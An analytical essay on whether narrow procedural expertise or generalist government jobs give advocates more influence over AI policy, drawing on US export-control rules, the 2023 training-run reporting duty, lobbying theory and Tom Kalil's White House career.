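# Narrow Expertise and Generalist Government Posts as Routes to Influence over AI Policy

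## What the two routes are and what counts as influence

AI governance consists of the norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, together with the policy work and research meant to make that go well. Dafoe (2022) defines the field in roughly these terms in *AI Governance*. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) adopts a broader definition from a United Nations report, which counts any initiative that addresses the challenges and risks of AI.

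Governments control the binding parts of AI policy, and people who want to influence governments disagree about how to get into a position to do so. Some advise narrow expertise, meaning detailed knowledge of one body of law, procedure, budget or technology. Others advise a generalist post, meaning a government job that covers many subjects and in which colleagues value the holder's judgement, relationships and knowledge of how government works.

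### The instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places stricter duties on developers of riskier systems. The United States has no federal equivalent. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury noted that New York and California had passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A bipartisan federal framework was still a discussion draft at the time.

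Presidents can act faster by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that cannot override a statute and that a successor can revoke. President Trump signed one on 2 June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

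Agency rules supply the detail that statutes leave open, and they bind companies directly. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports of AI chips, acted against a loophole that let Chinese companies rent time in third countries on advanced American chips they could not buy. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before supplying overseas data centres that sell significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects public comment, and it amends ten parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order of September 2026 made that phrase the federal government's preferred term for AI, according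 to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Budgets determine which programmes exist. The president proposes one each year and Congress sets the final numbers, about $6 trillion in total. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2024 federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications and $69 million on national AI research institutes.

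Technical standards are the least binding of these instruments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. According to *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), the framework treats governance as managing risk throughout a system's life. Standards gain force when a law, contract or purchasing rule refers to them.

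Few of the bodies that use these instruments were set up to deal with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 144 organisations with a role in governing general-purpose AI, only nine of which are dedicated AI regulators. Four in five of the institutions are older than their AI mandate. So a career in AI policy will often involve working in an office whose rules and habits developed around another subject. This matters to both camps, because such work requires mastering old procedures and finding one's way around old institutions.

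### Who does the work

Members of the US Congress employ personal staff, who handle everything that comes to one member's office, from constituents' problems to a range of policy areas. Committee staff work on the subjects of a single committee and do more of the drafting. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates committee jobs as more influential on AI and harder to get. It describes a common path in which people first join the personal staff of a member active on AI, then move to a committee. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan.

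The executive branch employs about three million people. The current administration chooses political appointees for the most senior roles, and they usually leave when it does, while career civil servants stay. Even in the White House, where about 2,000 people work, 80,000 Hours estimates that only about a tenth of the staff are appointees, though everyone there has to advance the administration's policies whatever their private views.

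Outside government, think-tank researchers publish analysis and brief officials, and lobbyists argue for the interests of their clients or employers. Contractors such as RAND work more closely with government, doing research that agencies commission. People often move in and out of government, sometimes because their party has lost an election. Advocates, who seek to change AI policy for reasons of principle, can hold any of these jobs.

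These people differ in the kind of power they have. The Bureau of Industry and Security can lawfully stop a shipment of chips. A White House office usually cannot, but it can steer the agency that can. A think tank has only its credibility with people who hold one of those powers. These people also need different skills. *Don’t Say “I Want to Work In AI Policy”* (henryj, 2025) describes policy as a pipeline from ideas to enforcement, in which research calls for deep subject knowledge, advocacy for political skill, and implementation for a grasp of bureaucratic process. Relationships matter in advocacy and implementation. On this view, "AI policy" is too vague a label for career advice.

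British ministers sit in Parliament, and a government with a majority can usually pass its bills, so the staff of individual legislators matter less than they do in Washington. Politically impartial civil servants hold nearly all official posts and stay when the government changes. The political appointees are a small group of special advisers. In the EU, the European Commission drafts almost all legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council of member states then amend and adopt. Permanent officials, most of whom enter by competitive examination, do much of the drafting. In both Britain and the EU, an advocate can spend a whole career in government without joining a party, which in Washington is rarely possible outside the civil service.

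### Two choices inside one dispute

In 2023, a contributor to an online forum about effective ways to do good advised people who want a safer world to become experts in specific, boring areas of policy. A reader replied that jobs inside government have far more impact and usually call for breadth.

Choosing between narrow expertise and a generalist government post involves two separate decisions, how broad a range of issues to cover and where to work. Real jobs exist for each combination of these choices.

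| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside government** | A licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security who reviews applications to export AI chips | A legislative assistant on a senator's personal staff who covers technology, energy and trade |
| **Outside government** | A lawyer in private practice who interprets chip export rules for clients | A company's head of government affairs, who follows everything from AI bills to tax |

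The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is an example of an outside specialist's work. Published on the day the November chip rule took effect, it analyzes the rule in enough detail to explain how a chip packager may rebut a presumption about a single export classification. Almost nobody on a senator's personal staff could write that or would be expected to. A former congressional fellow quoted in Horizon Launchpad's *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute* said the staffer's job is to "mobilize expertise" rather than to have it.

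The 2023 exchange framed the choice as one between the lawyer and the senator's aide, who differ in both depth of expertise and position. If the aide turns out to have more influence, the cause could be breadth or the job in the Senate. Comparing the lawyer with the licensing officer isolates the effect of position, since their depth is roughly the same. The effect of depth can then be seen by comparing the licensing officer with the aide, since both work in government. Most career advice makes neither comparison, which may explain much of the apparent disagreement. Some real jobs also fall between these examples. A committee aide works inside government and covers more than the licensing officer but much less than the senator's aide.

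AI safety organisations use the word "generalist" for something other than a person in a broad government policy job. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz and colleagues (2026) report a critical shortage of generalists, by which they mean programme managers, operators and leaders of organisations. These people keep a research group running and may never meet an official, so a shortage of them is no evidence for or against taking a broad policy job in government. From here on, "generalist" refers only to the government kind.

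### Four forms of influence

A person can influence policy by putting an issue on the agenda, writing the policy, carrying it out, or blocking it. One person is rarely well placed to do all four.

The standard account of agenda-setting comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people in and around US federal health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that flow more or less independently. In the first, conditions come to be seen as problems that government ought to fix. In the second, specialists propose policies and refine them, often for years. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and changes of personnel. A policy window is a short period when the streams can be joined, so that an issue has attention and a decision on it becomes possible. Among the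 examples 80,000 Hours gives are the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat-safety laws, which it passed four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. Because windows close quickly, proposals that nobody has worked out in advance tend to miss them.

Kingdon also found that visible figures, such as the president and prominent members of Congress, did most to decide which subjects got attention. Less visible people, such as academics, career officials and congressional staff, had more effect on which solutions were considered. An advocate who wants AI on the agenda may therefore need quite a different job from one who wants a particular clause in a bill.

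It is often hard to tell from a text who wrote it, and agencies seldom disclose this as bluntly as the Bureau of Industry and Security did for the November chip rule. The rule carries the name of the bureau, which holds the legal authority. But the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Crediting the rule to the bureau's own specialists because of the name on the title page would therefore be wrong, or at least very incomplete.

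Officials who carry out a policy can make it matter or let it lapse. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of controls on chip exports, is an extreme case. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, even though its drafters had won the contest over the text. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but formally did so only in November 2026. 80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas, and counts negotiating between agencies and drafting language that holds up as part of implementation.

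Blocking is the easiest of the four in the American system. A bill's supporters have to get it past committees, party leaders, both chambers and the president, while an opponent has to stop it at only one of those points. Executive orders can also be blocked, though at fewer points. Trump had planned to sign a version of the frontier-model order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

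None of these forms of influence is good or bad in itself. The staff who wrote the major opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018 had influence by any definition, but those laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl drove deaths up until 2022. 80,000 Hours warns people entering AI policy that they may never learn whether a measure they helped to pass did any good.

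### Why influence is hard to observe

An advocate choosing a career should care about counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person. We can observe only what happened. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is worst in politics, where each decision is close to unique.

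The postponed executive order shows that the difficulty arises even when the reporting is good. Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the order Trump signed, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. The callers changed what the government will ask of AI companies if Mitchell is right, but only delayed the order by twelve days if Lennett is. Even a full comparison of the drafts would not show what effect the calls had. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the May version, and he might have objected to them without the calls, or after talking to a staff member no reporter has named.

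Influence also depends on who would otherwise have filled the role, and this affects the two routes differently. A senator's office will fill its vacancy whether or not a particular advocate applies, so the advocate should be compared with the runner-up. If the runner-up would have given the same advice, the advocate's counterfactual influence is close to zero, however powerful the senator. It could be large even in a junior job if no other candidate cared about AI. A self-taught expert on an obscure regulation often has no runner-up, which may be an advantage or may mean only that no official wants the knowledge.

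A real effect can also be far too small to detect. Suppose an aide raises the chance that a clause survives from 50 to 60 per cent. That would be an excellent result for one career, but the record would show only whether the clause survived. To detect a difference of that size at the usual statistical thresholds, a researcher would need nearly 400 comparable clauses with such an aide and as many without, and no such set of AI clauses exists.

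The remaining evidence is testimony from the people involved, which is skewed. Lobbyists have reason to claim credit to impress clients, and organisations to impress donors, while a good congressional aide gives the credit to the member. Advisers also tend to work for people who already agree with them, so when a decision matches the advice, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the adviser persuaded anyone.

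## The case for narrow expertise in rules and procedures

The 2023 forum post in favour of specific, boring expertise came from the head of a foundation's grantmaking in biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing pandemics and biological attacks. The grantmaker thought newcomers to the field often had the wrong picture of policy work, imagining that they would design new United Nations bodies, apply abstract game theory or draw lessons from sweeping historical comparisons. One of the most successful people the grantmaker had met in biosecurity started out by getting very good at analysing obscure government budgets.

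### The argument

The post's first premise is that officials can act only on specific requests. The author sometimes collected biosecurity ideas for interested people in Washington, and found that broad ones, such as better disease monitoring, didn't help them. A useful idea specified the agency, the office within it that should act, which existing requirement that office should raise, and by how much. Someone who had worked both in government and as an outside consultant agreed, and compared broad requests to asking a government to improve education by improving teaching. An official who receives a broad request still has to find the legal authority, the money and the wording, and will usually have something more urgent to do.

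The second premise, that few people can write specific requests, is weaker as it stands. Washington has plenty of lawyers and lobbyists who know one set of rules extremely well, but most of them work for clients. Few people seem to have that knowledge and want to use it to reduce the risks from AI or engineered pathogens. The post gives no figures for this, and the scarcity must vary a lot between subjects.

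The third premise is that people learn faster when they work on specific proposals. Someone who proposes a change to a particular rule can find out fairly quickly that the agency lacks the authority, or tried the same thing years ago. The post contrasts this with a "strategy spiral", in which people spend many hours on high-level plans with no settled method and no contact with anyone who might use the result. One reader turned the advice into a procedure in which a newcomer talks to five or ten people who know the subject, writes down what a particular person should do, looks for evidence that the proposal is wrong, and publishes the result even if it is a dead end. The feedback is mostly about whether a proposal is feasible. An official can explain in one meeting why a reporting rule would not survive legal review, but a meeting can't establish whether the rule would make AI safer.

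The author suggested about a dozen subjects, among them:

- what the executive branch can do to make AI companies keep to voluntary security standards
- how liability law would treat the malicious use of a language model
- whether a regulator could recall a language model, as it can a faulty product
- how companies check who their customers are, and which statutes make them do it
- large bills that Congress renews regularly, such as the annual defence authorisation
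- tamper-evident technology of the kind used in voting machines

The list took about half an hour to write, with a lot of help from others. The author expected some of the subjects to lead nowhere, but would still rather see a junior person pursue one of them and then change course than attempt broad strategy.

Similar advice circulates well outside this community. A careers column in Foreign Policy advises people entering the American foreign-policy establishment to develop deep expertise in a critical domain, so that others seek out their views. Unlike the forum post, the column allows that domain to be broad.

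### Expertise as a subsidy

Political scientists have long known that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. This is odd if lobbying works by persuasion or by trading campaign money for votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists instead mostly give free research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who share their aims but lack the time to pursue them.

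The theory assumes that legislators have to work at an issue to influence it, and that their time, staff and information are limited. It also assumes that they care about several issues, some more than others, and that lobbyists are specialists by comparison. In the model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between progress on the lobbyist's issue, *Pa*, and progress on all other issues, *Po*, and chooses the achievable combination with the highest utility, *U(Pa, Po)*. Persuasion would change *U*, whereas a subsidy increases the range of combinations the legislator can achieve without changing *U*.

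In the model, outside help adds more AI work in an office that already spends a larger share of its time on AI. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI. An outside expert then does ten hours of AI work for it. The model's assumptions imply that the office will keep dividing its effort in the same proportions, so AI gets 11 of the 110 hours now available. The expert's ten hours add only one hour of AI work because the staff move the time they saved to other things. In an office that already spent half its time on AI, the same help would add five hours.

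Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is usually closer to a matching grant, in which the help grows with the effort the office puts in. An expert with a good amendment cannot introduce it, so an aide has to put other work aside and help develop it. If the first office gets one hour of help for each hour it spends on AI, and still spends ten, the total rises to 20 hours. The expert has again spent ten hours, but this time all of them go to AI.

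The model predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, leave opponents alone, and seldom approach the undecided, who might waste the help or use it for the other side. Among equally committed allies, they will prefer those who can get the most done, such as the leaders of the relevant committee. Groups with no money or votes to offer will still get meetings if their work is useful. Hall and Deardorff cite a senator from around 1960 who valued lobbyists because they could explain in half an hour what would take hours to learn by reading.

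This is a plausible account of how an unknown expert on export rules could come to matter in Congress. It also implies that the expert's influence depends on an ally who can act. If no legislator wants AI companies to report their training runs, even a perfect draft of the reporting clause will achieve very little. Hall and Deardorff point out that allied legislators, being generalists, may move to more promising issues when a proposal's chances fall, so the expert has to provide more help to get the same progress.

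Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the outcome is in doubt. They consider that combination fairly uncommon, since much of the work on a bill happens in committee or behind the scenes. Even then, the expert may do better to give an allied legislator arguments and a list of undecided colleagues to approach directly. Research since 2006 has found that lobbyists target wavering legislators on both sides as well as allies, so the theory's prediction about undecided legislators is probably too strong.

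Agencies often write the rules on AI, but the original model does not cover them. Hall and Miler extended it to legislators who intervene in agency decisions, which takes a good deal of effort for little reward. They studied a 1997 Environmental Protection Agency proposal to tighten limits on soot and smog, and argued that lobbyists subsidised the interventions of legislators who shared their view of the proposal. The evidence was clearest for public interest groups, which is encouraging for advocates without corporate money. Agency officials are also short of time, so a similar mechanism may work on them, but this extrapolates from studies of legislators.

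A subsidy also has to be in a form the recipient can use. Todd Moss, a former State Department official, argues in Horizon Launchpad's *How to shape policy from outside government* that a translator often has more leverage than an expert. The post's advice is probably consistent with this view, since the requests it recommends already translate expert knowledge into instructions for a named office.

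### From a broad aim to a reporting duty

"The government should know about large training runs" is the kind of broad aim the post warns against. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the largest runs produce the most capable models. In October 2023 President Biden turned this aim into a legal duty.

The government needed legal authority to demand information from private companies. No AI statute provided it, but the Defense Production Act did. This 1950 law lets presidents prepare industry to support national defence. One section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can meet defence needs. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau was already using it to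 survey critical industries.

**Duty.** Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, had to disclose three things:

- their training activities and how they protected them
- who held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they secured them
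- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous capabilities and other flaws

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power.

**Threshold.** The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by whether it could pose a serious risk to security. A company could dispute that, so the order also set numerical thresholds. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

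The bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any qualifying activity planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

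The proposed rule contains the sort of detail the post refers to. One note specifies that a multiply-accumulate, the basic arithmetic step in AI training, counts as two operations. Without it, a company could have counted each step as one and trained a model twice as large before it had to report. The bureau also proposed raising the connection speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Outside specialists could respond until 11 October. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

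President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That document rescinded many of Biden's orders, and its statement of purpose begins with diversity programmes and border policy. Better drafting of section 4.2 probably could not have prevented this. The president reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House that March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

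The history supports the post's first premise. The aim became a duty only after someone connected it to a statute, a number and an office that knew how to run surveys. These already existed, so the government began collecting information within three months, without a vote in Congress.

It is much weaker evidence that an outside expert makes the difference. The public documents do not identify who thought of using the Defense Production Act, and government lawyers may well have thought of it without help. If they did, an outsider with the same knowledge would have made no difference by suggesting it.

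The choice of statute also restricted what the government could ask for and why. The bureau had to justify questions about AI safety as questions about the defence industry, so it spent several paragraphs of its proposal on how makers of tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software use AI. The power it relied on only allowed it to collect information. Officials would have learned about a dangerous training run, but this power would not have let them stop it.

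The aim returned in a different form in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement whose threshold is a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. The order also bars reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the one Trump had revoked. However, different offices are in charge. Commerce has only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and the order does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security. An expert on the bureau's surveys who knew the 2023 policy well would therefore have known rather little about its successor.

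### Objections and replies

Several readers of the post thought it undervalued strategy research and big ideas. One of them, an economist, cited Michael Webb, who studied whether new ideas are getting harder to find in his doctoral work and later held senior positions in the British government and at DeepMind. The economist also listed abstract ideas that eventually changed policy on a large scale, including the neoliberal economics of the 1960s and 1970s, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and the theory behind Europe's carbon market.

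These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Webb's career shows that impressive research can get someone a good job, but not that the research changed a policy. The list of influential ideas contains only successes, and nobody knows how many equally abstract ideas had no effect. Europe's carbon market also needed people to write detailed rules on who would receive permits.

The reporting rule offers better evidence for the economist's side. When the bureau wrote that its threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use, it cited data from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI and that the economist had named as an example of strategy work with good feedback. So research that began with very broad questions about the future of AI ended up in a footnote to a proposed federal regulation. The economist also argued, it seems rightly, that whether research gets good feedback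 is separate from how broad it is. The post's complaint applies to strategy work that nobody checks, but journal referees can correct broad research too, and researchers can test it against a growing dataset. The two sides were not far apart, since the economist agreed that many people should become narrow experts and thought that detailed proposals had become more valuable over the previous year because a policy window seemed to have opened.

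Research can also be narrow in a way that doesn't help officials. *On the Value of Foxlike Thinking*, an essay by someone trained in political science about breaking into the Washington policy world, criticizes academic journals for pushing researchers towards very small questions because those can be settled conclusively. It recommends choosing a question because an agency could act on the answer, though a doctoral student may have to choose a different one to get published.

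Another reader found the suggested subjects too far removed from what matters, and preferred to start from questions such as what AI companies should do. This reader pointed to a list by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wanted experts on how the US government could best regulate large training runs, what tools it has for auditing technology companies, and where its controls on exports to China have gaps. He also listed how political debate about AI might polarise and which demonstrations of AI the public would react to most strongly.

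A third reader replied that Ngo's questions about regulation were good but would have an effect only once someone had broken them into narrower ones. The history of the reporting rule supports this, since in 2023 part of the answer to Ngo's question about training runs was an industrial survey office and a law from 1950. The objection is still somewhat useful as advice on how to choose a niche. Someone who starts from the aim and works down to the statute is less likely to spend years on voting-machine seals than someone who picks a niche because it is dull.

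The third reader doubted that anyone could become an expert on public opinion, since a $30,000 poll would do better than most people's judgement. The critic answered that today's polls reveal little about how people will react to AI systems that do not exist yet. That seems fair, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could predict the reaction.

A commenter with legal knowledge made a more practical criticism, that a lawyer or a dedicated law student could answer each of the post's questions in between a week and six months. The commenter then answered one of them, which was whether a company could patent a dangerous technology to keep others from developing it. The commenter said no, because a patent requires the inventor to publish a full description and protects the invention for only 20 years.

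That is good general advice, and it saved someone a research project, but it left out the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the Act, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security, and it withholds the patent while the order lasts. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous design out of circulation would need to know how officials use that power, which a quick answer to the original question would not cover.

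The criticism holds for questions that a published text can settle. A competent lawyer could have found the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act within days, and an advocate with money should probably hire one. And if a newcomer can master a niche in a year, so can many other people. The expert's remaining advantage is knowing which question to ask and having an answer ready when an official suddenly needs one. A lawyer who starts work after the White House has set a 90-day deadline may finish too late.

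The most awkward objection for outsiders comes from a reader of the post, whose view the author reports in a footnote. The reader thought that the most powerful version of this expertise basically requires a job in a government office, with all its tiresome procedures, and that people early in their careers therefore had a reason to choose government over research. Someone interviewed by Horizon Launchpad makes a related point, that people who have not yet worked in Washington do not know all the ways they need to think about a problem.

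Outsiders can make up part of the difference by asking. One commenter who needed an obscure fact about the Federal Reserve called a specialist at a think tank, who did not know it either but spent a surprising amount of time helping to find it. For the reporting rule, anyone could have read the statute, the delegation of authority and the bureau's regulations. But only someone who worked at the bureau could have told an outsider whether it had enough staff to run the survey, or how far its lawyers would stretch a defence statute to cover AI safety.

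The author largely accepted the footnote's point. Another footnote recommends an entry-level government job, or a think-tank job in close contact with an official who wants the analysis. A person may also work on a topic alone if they have a clear reason to think others undervalue it, but the author considered independent research a poor way to gain this kind of expertise.

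## The case for generalist posts inside government

One reader of the 2023 forum post strongly disagreed with it. The reader thought that mastering a boring topic made sense for someone set on staying outside government and advising policymakers as an academic expert. But the reader argued that anyone who wanted the most effect on policy should become a policymaker inside government, and that those jobs usually call for generalist skills. The reader suspected that the author had generalised from personal experience.

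The comment is a few lines long and gives no examples. It also makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that making decisions gives a person more influence than advising on them. The other is about who gets hired, and it could be true even if breadth didn't increase a person's influence once they had the job.

One commenter had found that knowing a lot about a topic did little to help people get policy jobs, and so recommended applying for one early. In their view, a newcomer would learn on the job what everyone in the field already knew, where the gaps were, and whether they liked the work. Even a job on the wrong subject would make the next one easier to get. Another commenter agreed that almost any policy job teaches people how institutions work.

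A series of talks by about a dozen US policy professionals included similar advice. One speaker said the first job is the hardest to get and is worth taking even if it has little impact. People with scientific backgrounds were told that even world experts seldom use their expertise in government, except in laboratories and a few subjects such as cryptography. If that is right, a machine-learning researcher who joins a senator's staff should expect to use little of their technical training.

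One of the speakers also considered who would get the job if an advocate didn't take it. Most people in policy don't focus on the risks that worried the audience, the speaker argued, so an advocate would make a difference just by caring about them. This is plausible for a general technology post, but less so for a job advertised as AI policy, which presumably attracts other people who care about AI.

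The view predates 2023. Matheny (2017) gave a talk on how effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can, could have an impact by entering government. He was then director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

### How a government job turns into influence

Much of the detail on how this works comes from Tom Kalil, who spent sixteen years on technology policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses. Wiblin and Harris (2019) interviewed him at length in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*.

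Some officials can commit the government's money largely on their own. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hires programme managers for about four years at a time, and candidates win the job by pitching a research programme. The director doesn't necessarily choose what to work on next. Because old programmes keep ending, about a quarter of the agency's budget, then $3.5 billion, becomes available for new ones each year. This is good evidence that working inside government gives people influence, but weak evidence for being a generalist, since Kalil thought the way to get a new programme was to find someone technically world class to run it.

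Most people in government share in decisions rather than making them alone. 80,000 Hours reports that some congressional offices let junior staff write legislation and lead meetings, while others are strictly hierarchical. It says outsiders can learn which kind an office is only by asking people who have worked there. State governments have smaller staffs with less technical knowledge, so one capable hire can matter more.

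An aide can also influence a decision by choosing what a superior reads. Presidents often decide by ticking a box on a memo. According to *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from Renaissance Philanthropy, which Kalil now runs, such a memo typically gives the background, the reason for deciding now, and the pros and cons of each option. A president is unlikely to choose an option that the memo leaves out. But Cecilia Muñoz, who ran Obama's Domestic Policy Council for five years, described her job in Statecraft's *How to Present Decisions to POTUS* as being an "honest broker", and an aide who keeps omitting options they dislike will probably stop being trusted with the job.

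Agencies often disagree. On security questions, officials from each agency first meet in a working group. If they can't agree and the issue matters enough, it goes to the deputy heads of the departments, then to the cabinet secretaries, then to the president. Obama used to complain that he saw only the hardest problems because others had already resolved the easier ones. So people well below the president must settle many of these disputes, and a specialist in one agency's rules sees only part of each one. AI policy often crosses agencies too. 80,000 Hours notes that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has brought agencies together on how to manage AI risks and evaluate AI systems. The office did not control the funding, but it helped shape how the agencies used their resources.

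Kalil thought that newcomers most misunderstood what happens after a policy is announced. He came to believe that announcing it was about a third of the work. Some agencies took a presidential order seriously, while others did the minimum because they were overwhelmed or had never liked the idea. Late in an administration, an agency could reasonably reply that it had more orders than it could carry out.

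Being inside also helps people see why a policy is failing and fix it. In 2013 Marina Nitze became chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had a backlog of more than 800,000 healthcare applications. She followed a veteran through the process, saw how fragmented the forms were, and built a single website for applying, which an outside analyst could only have recommended. Renaissance Philanthropy reports that about two million veterans have since used the site to get care.

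Finally, an insider may know that a policy window is about to open. During the Ebola epidemic, Kalil had heard a briefing on a DARPA project to give people the genetic instructions for making the antibodies of those who had survived a disease. This was expected to be much faster than developing a vaccine. He also knew that the White House was about to ask Congress for emergency money, since nobody had budgeted for Ebola, and he got some funding for the project added to the request. He mainly wanted to prepare for later epidemics, perhaps including engineered ones.

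The scientists at DARPA understood the antibodies far better than Kalil did, but he knew about a spending request in time to add something to it and had the standing to do so. However, 80,000 Hours also points to COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight because they had the right knowledge when officials went looking for it. A sudden opportunity can therefore favour either generalists or specialists.

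Other opportunities come on a predictable schedule. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* advises anyone who wants something from Congress to get it into a big spending bill or an obscure bipartisan one, because Congress usually passes few other substantive bills. An outsider can follow that schedule nearly as well as an aide can.

### Tom Kalil as a policy entrepreneur

Kalil had studied political science and international economics and was not a scientist. In 1987 he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign, early enough that there was little competition for the work. The campaign was interested in him partly because he knew about international trade, an issue on which the candidates disagreed. People he met there later asked him to write position papers for Bill Clinton, and then recommended him to Robert Rubin, the investment banker whom Clinton had chosen to run his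 new National Economic Council. Rubin was sceptical until he interviewed Kalil, who knew much more about technology policy than Rubin did. So Kalil, the best-known example of a generalist in this debate, got in partly through subject knowledge, though he only needed to know more than the people hiring him.

Kalil worked for Clinton from 1993 to 2001 and for Obama from 2009 to 2017, the second time at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. In *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017), he describes a policy entrepreneur as someone who spots or generates an idea, works out the options, helps to get a sound decision, and makes sure that agencies act on it. Some policy entrepreneurs care about one issue, but Kalil took up whatever good ideas other people brought him.

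In the late 1990s, for example, Kalil asked scientists what a federal push to engineer materials at the scale of billionths of a metre might achieve. One answer was a storage density of 10¹⁵ bits per cubic centimetre, which he described as a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the Library of Congress. He used a few examples like this to persuade his colleagues, and eventually Clinton, to launch the National Nanotechnology Initiative. By 2019 it had led to about $23 billion of research and survived three changes of president. Kalil thought his colleagues listened partly because he had been right before. In 1993 he had gone round the White House showing people the early web, which he had seen over a fast connection at DARPA.

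Kalil couldn't judge the science himself, so he asked many researchers and gave more weight to those with no history of overpromising. When scientists proposed what became Obama's BRAIN Initiative, he asked others whether the tools for measuring brain activity were ready. He also preferred to back a whole field instead of one approach within it. This did not always work. The government put money into flat-panel displays when Korea and Japan already dominated the market, and he doubted that much came of it.

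His methods for getting people to act were mostly simple, and Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office* describes several of them:

- He looked for whoever had the draft on their computer. People asked how he got lines into the State of the Union address, and the answer was that he had talked to the speechwriter. The hard part was building that relationship beforehand.
- He made it easy to say yes. If he wanted the president's science adviser to press a cabinet secretary, he drafted the email. If an agency had no expert for a project and no money to hire one, he asked whether it would provide a desk and a phone for someone who came free.
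- He ended meetings by agreeing on the very next step, then checked whether it had happened. Otherwise an agency that had heard from the White House only once might decide the matter wasn't a priority.

He also used the president's diary, because an event on it gave everyone involved a deadline they could not move. The most extreme example was NetDay, a plan for volunteers to connect California's schools to the internet. It was only an idea with a mock-up web page when Kalil passed it to Vice President Gore, who took it for a finished project and told Clinton. Clinton decided to announce it. Kalil and the engineer behind the idea spent the next week calling in favours to get company bosses to attend, and tens of thousands of volunteers eventually took part. An outsider with the same web page would not have got the president to announce the plan.

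None of this worked without a definite proposal. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil asks people to imagine a laptop that makes any press release they write come true, as long as they specify who will do what. Visitors to his White House office often told him that their issue should be a priority, but could not answer when he asked what that would look like. The 2023 post also criticizes vague requests, so the generalist and the advocate of narrow expertise agree that someone has to work out the details.

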